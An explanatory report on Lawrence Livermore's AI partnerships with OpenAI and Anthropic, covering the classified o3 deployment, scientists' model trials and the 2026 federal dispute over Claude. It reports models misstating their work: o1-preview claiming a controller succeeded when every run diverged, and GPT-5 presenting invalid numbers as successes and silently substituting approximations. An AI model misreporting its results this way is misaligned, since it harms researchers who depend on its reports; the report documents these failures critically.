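# Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's partnerships with OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies

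## Livermore's mission and the January 2025 agreement with OpenAI

Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory is a nuclear weapons laboratory in Livermore, California, east of San Francisco. The US Department of Energy (DOE) owns it, and a contractor, Lawrence Livermore National Security, LLC, runs it for the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of DOE responsible for US nuclear weapons. Livermore, Los Alamos and Sandia are the three laboratories that design US warheads and keep them in working order. Since late 2024 Livermore has also worked with companies that develop the most capable general-purpose AI models, chiefly OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and Anthropic, the maker of Claude. Under a January 2025 agreement, its scientists share an OpenAI model that runs on a supercomputer at Los Alamos, in New Mexico.

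### What Livermore does

The United States held its last nuclear test in 1992. Since then the weapons laboratories have had to judge from old test records, computer simulations and non-nuclear experiments whether ageing warheads would still work, a task called stockpile stewardship. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory assesses three weapons in the active stockpile every year, according to fact sheets in its *Lab at a Glance* (2025): the W80-1, the W87-0 and the B83. It also leads the design of the nuclear explosive package for two modernised warheads, the W80-4 for a new cruise missile and the W87-1 for the Sentinel intercontinental missile. More than 5,000 people at the laboratory, which had 9,563 employees in fiscal year 2024, contribute to this work. About $2.1 billion of that year's $3.25 billion in funding came from Defense Programs, the weapons side of the National Nuclear Security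 Administration (NNSA).

Two large machines supply much of the evidence. At the National Ignition Facility, 192 lasers fire into a cylinder the size of a pencil eraser and crush a capsule of hydrogen until its atoms fuse. In December 2022, a shot there used 2.05 megajoules of laser light to release 3.15 megajoules of fusion energy, the first fusion ignition in any laboratory. Weapons scientists use such shots to check whether their simulation codes correctly predict how matter behaves under conditions near those of a nuclear explosion.

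The simulations run on El Capitan, a supercomputer that Livermore shares with Los Alamos and Sandia. It can perform 2.79 quintillion calculations a second (2.79 exaflops). In SIGNAL Media's 2026 article *The LLNL Recruits Emerging Technologies for Nuclear Missile Modernization*, Brad Wallin, who manages Livermore's weapons programme, said El Capitan had moved to classified work in 2025 and was about 20 times faster than its predecessor. He said Livermore had not bought it with AI in mind and was "just jumping into" that use.

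### Classified networks and reasoning models

Weapons laboratories use more than one kind of computer network. Scientists can reach commercial chatbots from an unclassified network, which connects to the internet, if the laboratory's rules allow it. Weapon design data is restricted to classified networks, which are air-gapped (not connected to the internet) and open only to people with the right security clearance. A Vox reporter who visited Los Alamos in January 2026 for *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer* saw a robotic library of magnetic tapes that holds nuclear data too sensitive for any accessible network, even a classified one.

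Because of this separation, nobody may type a question that contains classified facts into a chatbot on the open internet.

The models at issue in 2025 were reasoning models. An ordinary language model starts answering immediately, producing one likely word at a time. A reasoning model first works through the problem in steps, and may try an approach, find an error and start over. It learns to do this through further training, in which the developer largely rewards correct final answers to problems in subjects such as mathematics and programming. OpenAI's o1, released in preview in September 2024, was an early example and the first of the company's "o-series". The method helps most with long technical problems, but it uses more computation per question, which a laboratory must supply from its own hardware if it runs the model itself.

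### How the agreement came about

OpenAI's publicised work with the weapons laboratories began with biology. On July 10, 2024, Los Alamos National Laboratory (2024) announced a joint study with OpenAI of how much a chatbot might help someone do the kind of laboratory work a biological weapon would require. In earlier tests, which involved only written tasks, GPT-4 had given people a mild boost in finding relevant information. The new study was to use GPT-4o, which also handles images and speech, and harmless stand-in tasks in a real laboratory. Los Alamos initially planned to test experts, but it later described non-experts engineering *E. coli* bacteria to make insulin in the laboratory with the AI's guidance.

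According to a timeline in OpenAI's *The First-Ever “Scientist AI Jam Session”*, researchers from Livermore and Los Alamos visited the company on October 30, 2024, for a "fireside chat" about what reasoning models could do for national science. Los Alamos had published a report on o1's preview version two weeks earlier. On December 6, OpenAI staff travelled to Livermore to see the National Ignition Facility, and the agreement followed on January 30, 2025. The timeline lists only events, so it doesn't show who proposed putting a model on a government supercomputer. But the joint research up to then had been at Los Alamos, which is probably part of the reason the model ended up there.

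### The terms as announced

OpenAI presented the deal at a meeting in Washington attended by its chief executive Sam Altman, members of Congress and representatives of the new Trump administration, according to Axios' *OpenAI to provide its models to Los Alamos, other national labs*. Each side also published its own announcement.

OpenAI's *Strengthening America's AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories* (2025) commits the company to working with Microsoft and to deploying "o1 or another o-series model" on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos, where researchers from all three weapons laboratories would share it. Microsoft's role is unclear. OpenAI called Microsoft its preferred partner for computing infrastructure, but the government owns Venado, and the Los Alamos announcement does not mention Microsoft.

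Under this agreement, Livermore supplies users. Neither announcement provides for running an OpenAI model on a Livermore computer, so its scientists depend on a machine that another laboratory operates, much as Los Alamos scientists depend on Livermore for El Capitan.

Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) stated that Venado would move to "a secure, classified network". OpenAI's version omits the word "classified", and its only hint of secret work is a reference to company researchers with security clearances. Both texts list nearly the same six uses, including treating disease, protecting the power grid and studying the forces that govern the universe. Most of that is open science, which is poorly suited to a classified machine because researchers without a clearance cannot log in. Vox reported that Venado's move cut off a number of scientific projects already under way.

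OpenAI covered nuclear work in one short paragraph. It described a laboratory programme for reducing the risk of nuclear war and securing nuclear materials and weapons around the world, and promised to support it "with careful and selective review of use cases" and with advice on AI safety from its cleared researchers. This gives a lopsided picture of what the weapons laboratories mainly do. At Livermore in fiscal 2024, nonproliferation and counterterrorism provided $260 million in funding, about an eighth as much as Defense Programs. The promise is also ambiguous about who reviews the use cases. Engadget's *OpenAI partners with US National Laboratories on research and nuclear weapon safety* took it to mean OpenAI's cleared staff. That is a natural reading, but the sentence could equally mean that they only give advice and someone else decides. Neither announcement gives grounds for rejecting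 a use.

OpenAI's announcement said that the national laboratories "host approximately 15,000 scientists". This figure is best read as a headcount, and it does not show how many of those scientists have an account on Venado. Engadget, however, reported that OpenAI would provide about 15,000 scientists with access. The Decoder placed all 15,000 at the three weapons laboratories and said they planned to use the system. OODA Loop's *OpenAI partners with U.S. National Laboratories on scientific research, nuclear weapons security* was more careful, saying that "up to 15,000" scientists "may be able to access" the models. Los Alamos gave no figure.

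The announcements do not include the contract's text, price or duration. They also include no breakdown of Venado's time among the three laboratories, so Livermore's share cannot be calculated from them.

### What changes when the model sits on a government machine

When someone uses ChatGPT in the ordinary way, their question goes to servers that OpenAI or its cloud supplier runs, and the answer comes back. The model weights, the billions of numbers that make up the trained model, stay on those servers. Subject to its contract with the customer, OpenAI can therefore record the questions, screen them for misuse, quickly replace the model with a newer one, or end the service.

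Sandia National Laboratories' *SandiaAI chat* explains that the laboratory set up a separate copy of ChatGPT in its own part of Microsoft's Azure cloud instead of buying a corporate licence. Employees can ask it sensitive but unclassified questions. The system still relies on a commercial cloud and would not be suitable for weapon design.

In May 2025, Vox reported, an OpenAI representative arrived at Los Alamos under armed guard with locked metal briefcases containing the weights of o3, the successor to o1, for use on Venado. The newsletter essay *classified frontier* (2026) explains that someone has to carry the model in because nobody can download it onto a network with no outside connection. Scientists now type their questions at desktop computers, as they would with any chatbot, but the questions and answers stay within the closed system.

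Because the laboratory holds the weights, OpenAI cannot read prompts, alter the model or switch it off from its own offices. Any screening for misuse has to run at the laboratory. Staff with clearances are the obvious way for OpenAI to learn how people use its model, so the clause about them matters more than its length suggests. Los Alamos has a copy of the model but does not own it, and the announcements do not cover what the licence allows it to do with that copy.

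Updates are slow for the same reason. Someone would presumably have to bring in a newer model by hand, as with the first one, though no announcement describes a procedure or a schedule. A fixed version has some appeal for scientists who want to repeat earlier work under the same conditions, but it falls behind the models the company offers online.

### Venado in use

Los Alamos opened Venado in April 2024 and used it for a year of unclassified research on subjects such as materials, DNA and the electricity grid. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Venado's Yearlong Voyage Powers Vital AI Science* (2025), the laboratory had always intended to move the machine to a secure network, and it moved up the date because of the pace of AI.

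Accounts differ on when Venado moved to the secure network. Vox reports that o3 initially served a wide range of science and that the machine moved in August 2025. But the laboratory was already writing about the move in May, the month of the briefcase delivery, and on August 28 it said only that the change had happened "earlier this year". If the laboratory is right, o3 ran on Venado only briefly, or not at all, before the move.

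On that day in August, Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced that Venado was running o3 on its classified network. The machine has 2,560 NVIDIA Grace Hopper superchips, each combining a conventional processor with a graphics processor suited to AI, and then ranked as the 19th-fastest supercomputer in the world. NNSA (2025) issued almost the same text but wrote "o-series" instead of o3. OpenAI's later statements refer to "advanced reasoning models" without naming any. Since o3 dates from April 2025, Venado's users are working with an old model unless someone has installed a newer one.

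The August announcement describes plans for work on how plutonium ages and on effective guardrails against biological threats. A warhead's plutonium core decays radioactively, which slowly damages its structure. Without nuclear tests, the laboratories have to predict how long a core will stay reliable. The announcement contains no results from either line of work.

Accounts since then have mostly been impressions. Gary Grider, who directs high-performance computing at Los Alamos, told Vox that demand was overwhelming from the outset, and said, "I was surprised how fast people became dependent on it". Mike Lang, of the laboratory's National Security AI Office, spoke of using AI on classified data to look for safer high explosives and for weapon components that are cheaper and easier to make. This is weapons work, and it goes well beyond the nuclear security programme that OpenAI had described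 in January. However, Lang was describing possible uses of AI tools in general. Venado also runs conventional weapon simulations, so a calculation done on the machine did not necessarily involve o3.

The displaced open science is due to move to one of two more supercomputers planned for Los Alamos, Mission and Vision. NNSA (2026) presented the plans in July 2026. Vox had reported that one machine would serve weapons research and the other less restricted work.

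### The later agreements with DOE

On December 18, 2025, OpenAI and DOE signed a memorandum of understanding that covers the whole department. According to OpenAI's *Deepening our collaboration with the U.S. Department of Energy* (2025), it sets up a framework for sharing information and coordinating work, including work on the Genesis Mission, DOE's programme to build a national AI platform for science. Any project needs a follow-on agreement, so the memorandum itself commits them to rather little. In the same piece, OpenAI mentions Livermore only as one of the laboratories that share Venado.

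OpenAI made firmer promises on July 22, 2026, in *Advancing the next era of national science*. It pledged $4 million of access to Codex, its programming tool, for about 2,000 Genesis researchers at national laboratories and universities. Another $3 million will support two large research campaigns, including a search for better superconductors, through OpenAI's API, which lets customers' software send requests to its models. Participating researchers can also get up to $10 million of API use for $2.5 million. Selected laboratory staff are to receive early access to new models, a biology model called GPT‑Rosalind, and stronger cybersecurity tools.

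OpenAI did not give a price for Venado in that statement either. The Codex and API offers provide access to models, but they don't mention handing over weights and don't extend to a classified network. A Livermore scientist in the Genesis programme could therefore have a recent OpenAI model for open research and, for weapons work, whichever model Los Alamos last installed.

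## Tests by laboratory scientists, from the first o1 study to the AI Jam

Laboratory scientists began testing reasoning models several months before OpenAI agreed to put one on Venado. The first trial was improvised. Researchers from Los Alamos were at a meeting at the University of Michigan when OpenAI released o1-preview on September 12, 2024, and discussion of the model took over the meeting. Argonne National Laboratory held a larger session that November. In February 2025, about 1,500 scientists at nine laboratories, including Livermore, spent a day on a similar exercise called the 1,000 Scientist AI Jam.

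### Los Alamos, September 2024

In *Implications of new Reasoning Capabilities for Science and Security*, Pruet, Duraisamy and colleagues (2024) describe how almost twenty researchers tried the model over the following days. Each chose a substantial piece of technical work and had five and a half days to do it with o1-preview. Most took three working days. They covered 16 problems, from power grids to the geometry of colour, and scored each from 1 to 5 on the novelty of the ideas, the gain in productivity, the quality of the solution, the importance of having access to the tool, and the kind of colleague the model resembled, from high-school student to postdoc.

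The model scored well on productivity but only modestly on novelty. Participants rated the solution acceptable or better in 80% of projects and strong or better in 40%. Most compared the model to a master's or doctoral student, and one compared it to a postdoc.

One success came from criticality safety, which aims to prevent accidental chain reactions in nuclear material during storage or processing. Engineers simulate an arrangement of material and compute its neutron multiplication factor, which reaches 1 when a chain reaction can sustain itself. Because simulations are never exact, the engineers set a limit below 1, based on the errors (biases) their code makes on benchmark experiments. A method called Whisper weights each benchmark and combines the biases into a distribution for the worst bias. Its developers had chosen the weights by trial and error, and the researcher wanted a statistical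 justification for the formula.

An earlier question had led o1-preview to equations that resembled Whisper's. From these the researcher guessed that each weight can be read as the probability that a benchmark belongs in the sample. Suppose benchmark *i* has weight *wᵢ*, and *Fᵢ(x)* is the probability that its bias is no larger than *x*. If the benchmarks are independent, the probability that no included bias exceeds *x* is the product of the terms 1 − *wᵢ* + *wᵢFᵢ(x)*. o1-preview proved this idea almost instantly, by a route the researcher would not have thought of first. According to the write-up, this was a small step towards making Whisper more rigorous, and the model could double productivity on this sort of algebra.

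The clearest failure was in control theory. A researcher asked o1-preview to solve a problem from their own doctoral work, which was to steady an unstable system when the effect of the controls keeps reversing at unknown times, like driving a car whose steering wheel sometimes works backwards. The model suggested a technique that works only if the unknown direction of the controls never changes, and supported it with a faulty proof. When the researcher asked for simulations, o1-preview reported that one controller had worked from all 100 starting points, but when the researcher ran the code, every trajectory diverged. The model then attributed the failure to numerical errors and produced a more precise version of the program, which failed in the same way. GPT-4o, an older model, had correctly reported that none of its ten controllers worked.

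That researcher already knew the answer, but a colleague with some background in fusion physics, short of expert level, had a harder time judging the models' work. The colleague asked o1-preview and GPT-4o to design fuel capsules for laser fusion, and ran about ten simulations for each case. The best designs produced around 10¹⁶ neutrons, whereas conventional optimisation software had earlier reached well over 10¹⁸. The explanations from o1-preview sounded like a professional designer's, but one had basic physics backwards, stating that stronger X-ray emission would reduce unwanted early heating of the fuel. The colleague warned that such errors were easy to miss, but was still "very impressed".

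The ratings are better evidence of what scientists thought of the model than of how well it performed. Participants picked their own problems and graded their own results, and nobody did the same work without the model for comparison. Pruet and colleagues state that the study was not meant to be rigorous and that no survey specialist helped with the scales. Some individual estimates are more informative. In a project on quantum algorithms, tedious algebra that would have taken a day took about an hour with the model, including the time to check it. The researcher thought the gain depended heavily on being able to check answers quickly.

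### Argonne, November 2024

Argonne adopted the same five questions as part of a broader evaluation method, which Cappello, Madireddy and colleagues (2025) describe in *EAIRA*. The method combines multiple-choice and open questions with two kinds of experiment. In a "lab-style" experiment, researchers take several models through one research problem and grade each step. This gives detailed results, but it took two people five to six hours. A "field-style" experiment collects conversations from many scientists working on their own problems, so it covers far more problems in less depth.

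Two of the paper's authors work at Livermore, and specialists from the lab helped develop one of its tests, ChemRisk, which measures how much a model knows about properties relevant to explosives, such as crystal density. This knowledge makes a model useful to weapons chemists but is worrying in a public chatbot. On a small subset of questions, o1 got every molecular-design question right and GPT-4o got 40%, while both scored 60% on synthesis.

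In the first field-style session, on November 1, 2024, Argonne researchers had 180 recorded conversations with o1-preview through the laboratory's own gateway to OpenAI models. In a survey afterwards, 82% of respondents called such models very important or critical to their team's success, 59% saw a clear gain in productivity, and 51% compared the model to a doctoral student or postdoc. Half rated its solutions strong or exceptional, but only 21% found them notably novel.

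The paper lists the 59% under "Strength" and the 51% under "Productivity". These labels appear to be swapped, because "strength" in the Los Alamos survey meant the comparison with a colleague. The figures are probably correct, because the paper describes the answers clearly and repeats those descriptions later without the labels.

Argonne's larger group largely agreed with Los Alamos that the model sped up work more than it supplied new ideas. The main weakness of both trials is that they relied on users' impressions of how the model did on problems they had chosen themselves.

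To find out which skills were weak, the Argonne team used Llama 3.3, an open model from Meta, to score o1-preview on 29 scientific skills based on 125 of the transcripts. The scores were high for subject knowledge and clear communication but showed weaknesses in experimental design and the critical evaluation of evidence.

The judge model, Llama 3.3, scored 47% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, in the paper's benchmark runs, yet the team had picked the transcripts partly because they required doctoral-level expertise. A model that can't solve a problem may still give an answer a high score because it is fluent and well organised. Cappello and colleagues warn that models tend to score more generously than human reviewers, and they treat the scores as a proof of concept that people still need to validate.

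### The AI Jam and its rules

Nine laboratories hosted the Jam on February 28, 2025. Livermore and Los Alamos were the only weapons laboratories among them; the others were Argonne, Oak Ridge, Brookhaven, Berkeley, Idaho, Princeton Plasma Physics and Pacific Northwest. Nearly 50 people from Sandia joined the Los Alamos session, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Laboratory researchers converge to test and train scientific AI models* (2025). Scientists tried problems from their own fields on OpenAI models, including o1-pro and o3-mini, and OpenAI staff helped in person. Some also used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic had released that week.

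Livermore supplied about a fifth of the participants. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (2025) reported that over 300 of its experts took part, more than Los Alamos and Sandia combined. Brian Spears, a physicist who directs the laboratory's AI Innovation Incubator, said he wanted staff to learn "what they can do with them and what they can't yet do with them". The laboratory's newsletter listed data analysis as one area of testing but gave no results for particular problems.

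The rules, published in Argonne National Laboratory's *1000-Scientist AI Jam Session* (2025), gave several parties a chance to remove material. Participants recorded their prompts, the answers and their own notes, and could redact anything they had entered by mistake. The organisers then combined the records from all the laboratories. Laboratory leaders checked the combined records for sensitive information, including facts that might be harmless separately but revealing together, before the companies received them. Each company then reviewed the sessions that had used its own models and could flag items for removal for any reason.

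The laboratories and the companies may use the final corpus for research and to develop, train and evaluate models. The laboratories may share it with companies that join later Jams, but nobody may pass it to outsiders.

This material is valuable to an AI developer because working scientists seldom write out research problems and then assess a model's answers step by step. However, training on the corpus makes it less useful as a test, since a later model might do well on a problem because it had already seen the problem and the scientist's comments. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *National labs, industry host ‘jam session’ to test AI models* describes laying the groundwork for benchmark problems as one purpose of such events, but the rules don't reserve any problems for testing.

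Participating laboratories and companies must also review any publication based on the corpus, for a period that the rules left undecided. External publications may not link results to a named model unless every participating AI company agrees, case by case. OpenAI or Anthropic could therefore block a published comparison of their models. Some caution is justified, because scientists chose their own problems and did not all use the same models, so a simple ranking could mislead. But only the laboratories that took part can look up which model did better at what, and other government buyers can't learn this from the Jam.

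### Counts, scores and individual results

The attendance figures differ, and the counts of what attendees did differ more. Livermore reported over 1,400 attendees, OpenAI about 1,500, and Plata and Yazak more than 1,600 in *It's Time to Jam*, an article for Brookhaven. OpenAI published its counts of what attendees did soon after the event, and Argonne's appear in slides for a June 2026 tutorial by Cappello, Getty and colleagues, *Evaluation of AI Model Scientific Skills*. The table uses 1,500 scientists for both sets of counts.

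| Count | Problems | Prompts or responses | Per problem | Per scientist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 4,000+ | 20,000+ | about 5.0 | about 13 |
| Argonne slides, all laboratories | 2,800+ | 15,000+ | about 5.4 | about 10 |
| Argonne slides, Argonne only | 720 | 2,500 | about 3.5 | not given |

Neither source explains the gap. The slides include only responses that someone had assessed, and contributing to the corpus was voluntary, so the lower totals may leave out work that people withheld, redacted or didn't rate. OpenAI may have counted everything participants typed. Both counts have a similar number of prompts per problem, which suggests that whole problems are missing from the lower one, perhaps because some participants submitted nothing. By either count, a typical scientist worked on two or three problems and sent 10 to 13 prompts, which is enough to form a first impression but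 hardly enough for a research project.

The slides also include one overall score, "~2.8" on a scale from 1 to 5, in a chart of the models' scientific skills averaged over the whole corpus. A model acting as judge, rather than the scientists, assigned these scores.

Cappello and colleagues note that the result held when they replaced GPT-4o with o1 as the judge. This is only mildly reassuring, because both judges come from OpenAI, which also made many of the models under test, and similar models may overlook the same mistakes. A judge that only reads text also cannot determine whether a program runs. In the Los Alamos control problem, the written answer reported success in all 100 cases, and a person discovered the failure only by running the code. The Jam corpus contains scientists' own assessments, so the team could test the judge against them, but the slide includes no such comparison.

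At Brookhaven, participant Paul Baity asked the model to extend an open-source physics simulation. It quickly wrote the files defining a new particle, but got the particle's spin wrong and couldn't work out which other files should use them. Baity got working code after troubleshooting for most of the day, and concluded that for moderately complex tasks, writing the prompts probably takes as long as writing the code. His colleague Kuan-Chieh Hsu did not solve the problem he had brought, but found the model very good at gathering and summarising information.

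At Los Alamos, Russell Bent got better results with a narrower task. The model correctly identified many published formulations of natural gas flow through pipelines, then wrote code that he could add directly to his existing program. The result was much easier to judge because Bent could compare it with versions he had built before.

In its announcement, *1,000 Scientist AI Jam Session* (2025), OpenAI promised a follow-up report on how scientists could use AI models. That report does not appear to be public. OpenAI's later summary gives participation figures and lists topics but doesn't assess the models' answers.

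Pacific Northwest National Laboratory's *Researchers Put Frontier AI Models Through Paces to See What Sticks* (2025) describes the Jam as the first of several, with later ones to include other companies' models. No second Jam seems to have taken place. On July 10, 2026, nearly 100 Livermore students, mentors and staff joined a cross-laboratory clinic, where they worked with agentic tools, which let a model carry out a task over many steps. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (2026) describes the clinic as practical training rather than an evaluation.

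### Tests of later models

The models in these trials are long out of date. By June 2026, slides by Cappello and colleagues listed Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro among the year's leading models. The published tests that allow some comparison over time are case studies, the latest from 2025.

One case in the slides is air moving through a wind tunnel at close to the speed of sound, where a shock wave can form. A stable calculation has to take its information from the upstream side, a technique called upwinding. In 2024 none of the models found this technique. In 2025 an expert gave the problem to o1-pro and Claude 3.7 and judged the improvement impressive, worthy of good grades for a doctoral student, but concluded "I still have a job." The models' answers reflected much of the literature and identified a possible shock, but neither model produced a program that would simulate the shock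 correctly.

*Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (Bubeck, Coester and colleagues, 2025) includes the most detailed case from Livermore, written by Spears. Half of the collection's 14 authors have an OpenAI affiliation. In a capsule at the National Ignition Facility, fusion starts in a hot centre and has to spread as a burn wave into the cold, dense fuel around it. Spears wanted to know how the density should rise between the two regions for the wave to travel fastest.

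He asked GPT-5 Pro to build a simplified model, a sphere in which the material does not move. The temperature at each point depends on heat conduction, losses through radiation, and heating by alpha particles, the helium nuclei that fusion produces. At a distance *d* from the edge of the hot centre, the density follows

ρ(*d*) = ρ₀ + *s·d* + *c·d*²,

where ρ₀ is the density of the hot centre, *s* is the slope and *c* the curvature. The program rescales this curve so that it meets the density of the cold fuel at the far end. It then tries different values of *s* and *c* and measures the speed of the wave, which peaked at about 100 kilometres a second.

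GPT-5 set up the equations with little help and wrote the code in minutes. Spears thought writing solid code himself would have taken a few working days. He spent several more hours finding realistic conditions, and in that work he considered GPT-5 "a bad designer". It presented noise and invalid numbers as successes, and sometimes replaced a detailed calculation with an approximation without telling him. It usually fixed a problem once he pointed it out, but he stressed that only an expert would know when to object.

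As a check, Spears had GPT-5 explain the result in terms of energy balance. According to this explanation, the best profiles begin with a gentle rise in density, so that conduction and alpha particles can warm the fuel before the wave arrives. A formula based on this explanation matched the simulations fairly well, which Spears took as evidence that the model had not misled him.

The published details undercut that check. With the values that gave the fastest waves, the density formula mostly produces the opposite shape, a steep rise that then levels off. The printed program also defines a function for how far alpha particles travel but never uses it, so the particles' energy stays where the fusion happened and can't directly heat the fuel ahead. Unless Spears ran a different version, the explanation relies on a process missing from the simulation, which is the sort of silent shortcut he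 had warned about.

Spears estimated that six hours with GPT-5 had replaced six person-months of work, a gain of "about a factor of 1000". At roughly 160 working hours a month, the gain is nearer 160, which would still be remarkable. Both figures depend on his own guess about how long the project would otherwise have taken. He also has a professional stake in the technology, and a 2026 event agenda from the U.S. Department of Energy lists him as technical director of the Genesis Mission. His conversation with GPT-5 is public, so it concerns open physics and gives no direct evidence of how well a model handles classified weapons data.

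## Claude at Livermore and the 2026 federal order to stop using it

Individual scientists at Livermore were testing OpenAI's models when a rival company, Anthropic, announced on July 9, 2025 that the laboratory was extending Claude for Enterprise to its whole staff of about 10,000. The product is a version of Anthropic's chatbot for large organisations. Less than eight months later, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology.

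### The rollout

The expansion followed a pilot and a March 2025 event called aiEDGE for Innovation Day. Anthropic gives no details about the pilot. About 3,200 scientists and operational staff attended the event, roughly ten times the number of Livermore people who had joined the AI Jam a few weeks earlier. Anthropic writes that attendees "experienced firsthand" how Claude could help with research, which could mean that they used it or watched demonstrations.

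The announcement lists uses across much of the laboratory. Emergency teams can use Claude to analyse data from the National Atmospheric Release Advisory Center to help them respond to nuclear, chemical or biological incidents. Other staff can use it for fusion research, 3D printing, biological simulations, supercomputer code and routine paperwork. The model can take in hundreds of documents, or a program of more than 100,000 lines, in a single query. Administrators can limit access by role and keep a log of activity.

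Climate science seems to have dropped out of the list of fields. FedScoop's *Anthropic makes generative AI widely available at major national lab* reported that the announcement mentioned it, but Anthropic updated the text two days later with information from Livermore, and that version doesn't.

Greg Herweg, Livermore's chief technology officer, said the partnership showed how AI could "amplify the capabilities of world-class researchers", but the announcement gives no example of a result. Neither Anthropic nor the laboratory appears to have published the number of active users, the hours saved or any research that depended on Claude. The 10,000 figure is the number of people who could have an account, which is more or less everyone at the laboratory.

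### Which data staff could use

Anthropic's announcement mentions nuclear deterrence and teams "potentially spanning classified and unclassified projects". It does not mention putting Claude on a classified network, as Los Alamos did with OpenAI's o3 on Venado, and the security approval Anthropic was seeking covers only unclassified data.

That approval comes from the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program, or FedRAMP, which sets security standards for cloud services that agencies use. Its strictest level, FedRAMP High, is for unclassified information whose loss or exposure could do severe harm. FedScoop reported that Livermore would get a FedRAMP High version of Claude once the government had approved it. Until then, staff were not allowed to enter data that required this level into Claude.

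The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) dates a FedRAMP High authorisation for Claude to June 2025, a month before FedScoop described the service as forthcoming. Both may be right, because an authorisation applies to a particular cloud service. The June approval may have covered Claude on another company's cloud but not the product Livermore was buying.

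The ruling also describes a problem that could arise at Livermore. Anthropic's commercial models have safeguards that can detect harmful requests and sometimes block them. In 2025, a commercial version used by the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention refused some staff prompts until Anthropic and its partners adjusted the service. Livermore's biologists also study dangerous agents, and its weapons scientists have good reasons to ask questions that would look alarming coming from other people.

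### Anthropic's nuclear-risk work with NNSA

NNSA had a separate relationship with Anthropic, aimed at keeping Claude from helping people build nuclear weapons. The agency had tested Claude for nuclear risks, and in August 2025 it and Anthropic began building a tool to detect when someone was seeking nuclear knowledge for harmful purposes, according to Salem (2026), in *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA*. The tool, which Anthropic calls a nuclear risk classifier, sorts conversations into harmless and worrying ones. This is hard because a student of reactor physics and a would-be bomb maker may start with similar questions, and much of the knowledge about which details matter is secret.

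Whether Livermore had any part in the classifier work is undocumented. Anthropic lists the classifier and the Livermore rollout as separate projects with DOE.

### The refusal and the order

The dispute that put both projects at risk began at the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. In July 2025 it awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI agreements worth up to $200 million each. That autumn, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, officials told Anthropic it had to allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. The company gave up most of its restrictions but kept those against lethal autonomous warfare and the mass surveillance of Americans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare and that existing law had not anticipated the surveillance AI made possible.

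Buntz (2026) reported in *Can your lab still use Claude?* that Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, replied that federal law already restricted the disputed uses. Michael also said that "you have to trust your military to do the right thing". One argument was about nuclear war. Salem, citing the Washington Post, wrote that the standoff came to a head over whether the military could use Claude to help shoot down a ballistic missile heading for the United States.

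On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it didn't, he said, he would either label the company a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply it. The two threats are hard to reconcile, since the first implies that Anthropic is a danger and the second that it is indispensable. Amodei publicly refused on February 26.

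Trump posted his order the next afternoon, about an hour before the deadline. He told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately and mentioned a six-month phase-out for "Agencies like the Department of War". Hegseth followed with a post directing his department to make the designation. He also barred every contractor, supplier or partner of the military from any commercial activity with Anthropic.

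Axios' *These federal agencies may have a Claude problem now* named Livermore and Lawrence Berkeley as DOE laboratories where staff had access to Claude. Early the following week, NNSA told its teams to "pause work" it funded that used Anthropic's AI, and sent the company stop-work orders. An NNSA spokesperson told Salem that DOE was reviewing all its existing contracts with Anthropic and uses of the company's technology.

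### Why Livermore's position was unclear

Livermore's staff work for DOE's contractor, not for the government. Trump's order applied to agencies but did not specify whether a contractor's use of the chatbot counted as use by an agency.

It was also unclear who the six-month grace period covered. Salem took it to apply to agencies in general, while Buntz described a phase-out for military users. If Buntz was right, a DOE laboratory would have had to stop using Claude at once.

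Taken literally, Hegseth's ban covered every company that did business with the military, including its work for other customers. Livermore's contractor answers to DOE, but it designs warheads for the military's missiles, and nobody had explained whether that made it a military "partner". Buntz reported that defence contractors and federally funded laboratories did not know whether they could keep using Claude. Some teams were freezing new deployments or separating their accounts by contract while they waited for an answer.

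The formal designation, which Hegseth signed on March 3, was much narrower than his post. It was based on section 3252 of the US military code, which Congress passed in 2010 to deal with adversaries who might sabotage military systems. As the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California explains, that law lets the secretary keep a supplier out of certain sensitive Pentagon systems. It gives him no power over what other agencies buy. The most direct constraint on Livermore was therefore probably NNSA's instruction, because NNSA provides most of the laboratory's funding.

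### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic sued on March 9. On March 26, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco temporarily blocked the measures. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Preliminary Injunction Order* (2026) barred the agencies in the case from carrying out Trump's order and from giving contractors any instruction based on it. DOE was among those agencies, according to Kilpatrick Townsend's *Anthropic Granted Preliminary Injunction by Federal Court Regarding “Supply Chain Risk” Designation*. Once the injunction took effect a week later, NNSA could no longer enforce its pause. But the order did not require anyone to use Claude, and DOE could still drop it for a lawful reason.

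On April 3 the General Services Administration, which handles much of the government's purchasing, restored Anthropic's products to its services, according to the legal bulletin *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*. The government also acknowledged that the designation did not stop military contractors from using Claude in their commercial work.

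In her final ruling on August 27, Lin found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for criticising it in public and had denied the company a fair chance to respond. The government conceded that Hegseth had no legal basis for his ban on all commercial activity. Lin also held that DOE and eight other departments and agencies, including the Pentagon, had acted unlawfully in ordering an end to their use of Anthropic's products. She cleared five others on that claim because they had taken only interim steps. She treated DOE's decision as final, although NNSA had used the word "pause".

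The Pentagon had also excluded Claude under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, and Anthropic challenged that decision in a second case, in the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. The court upheld the exclusion on September 25, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). The vote was 2–1. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reported that the majority found "ample support" for the Pentagon's view that Claude posed a national-security risk of the kind the 2018 law covers.

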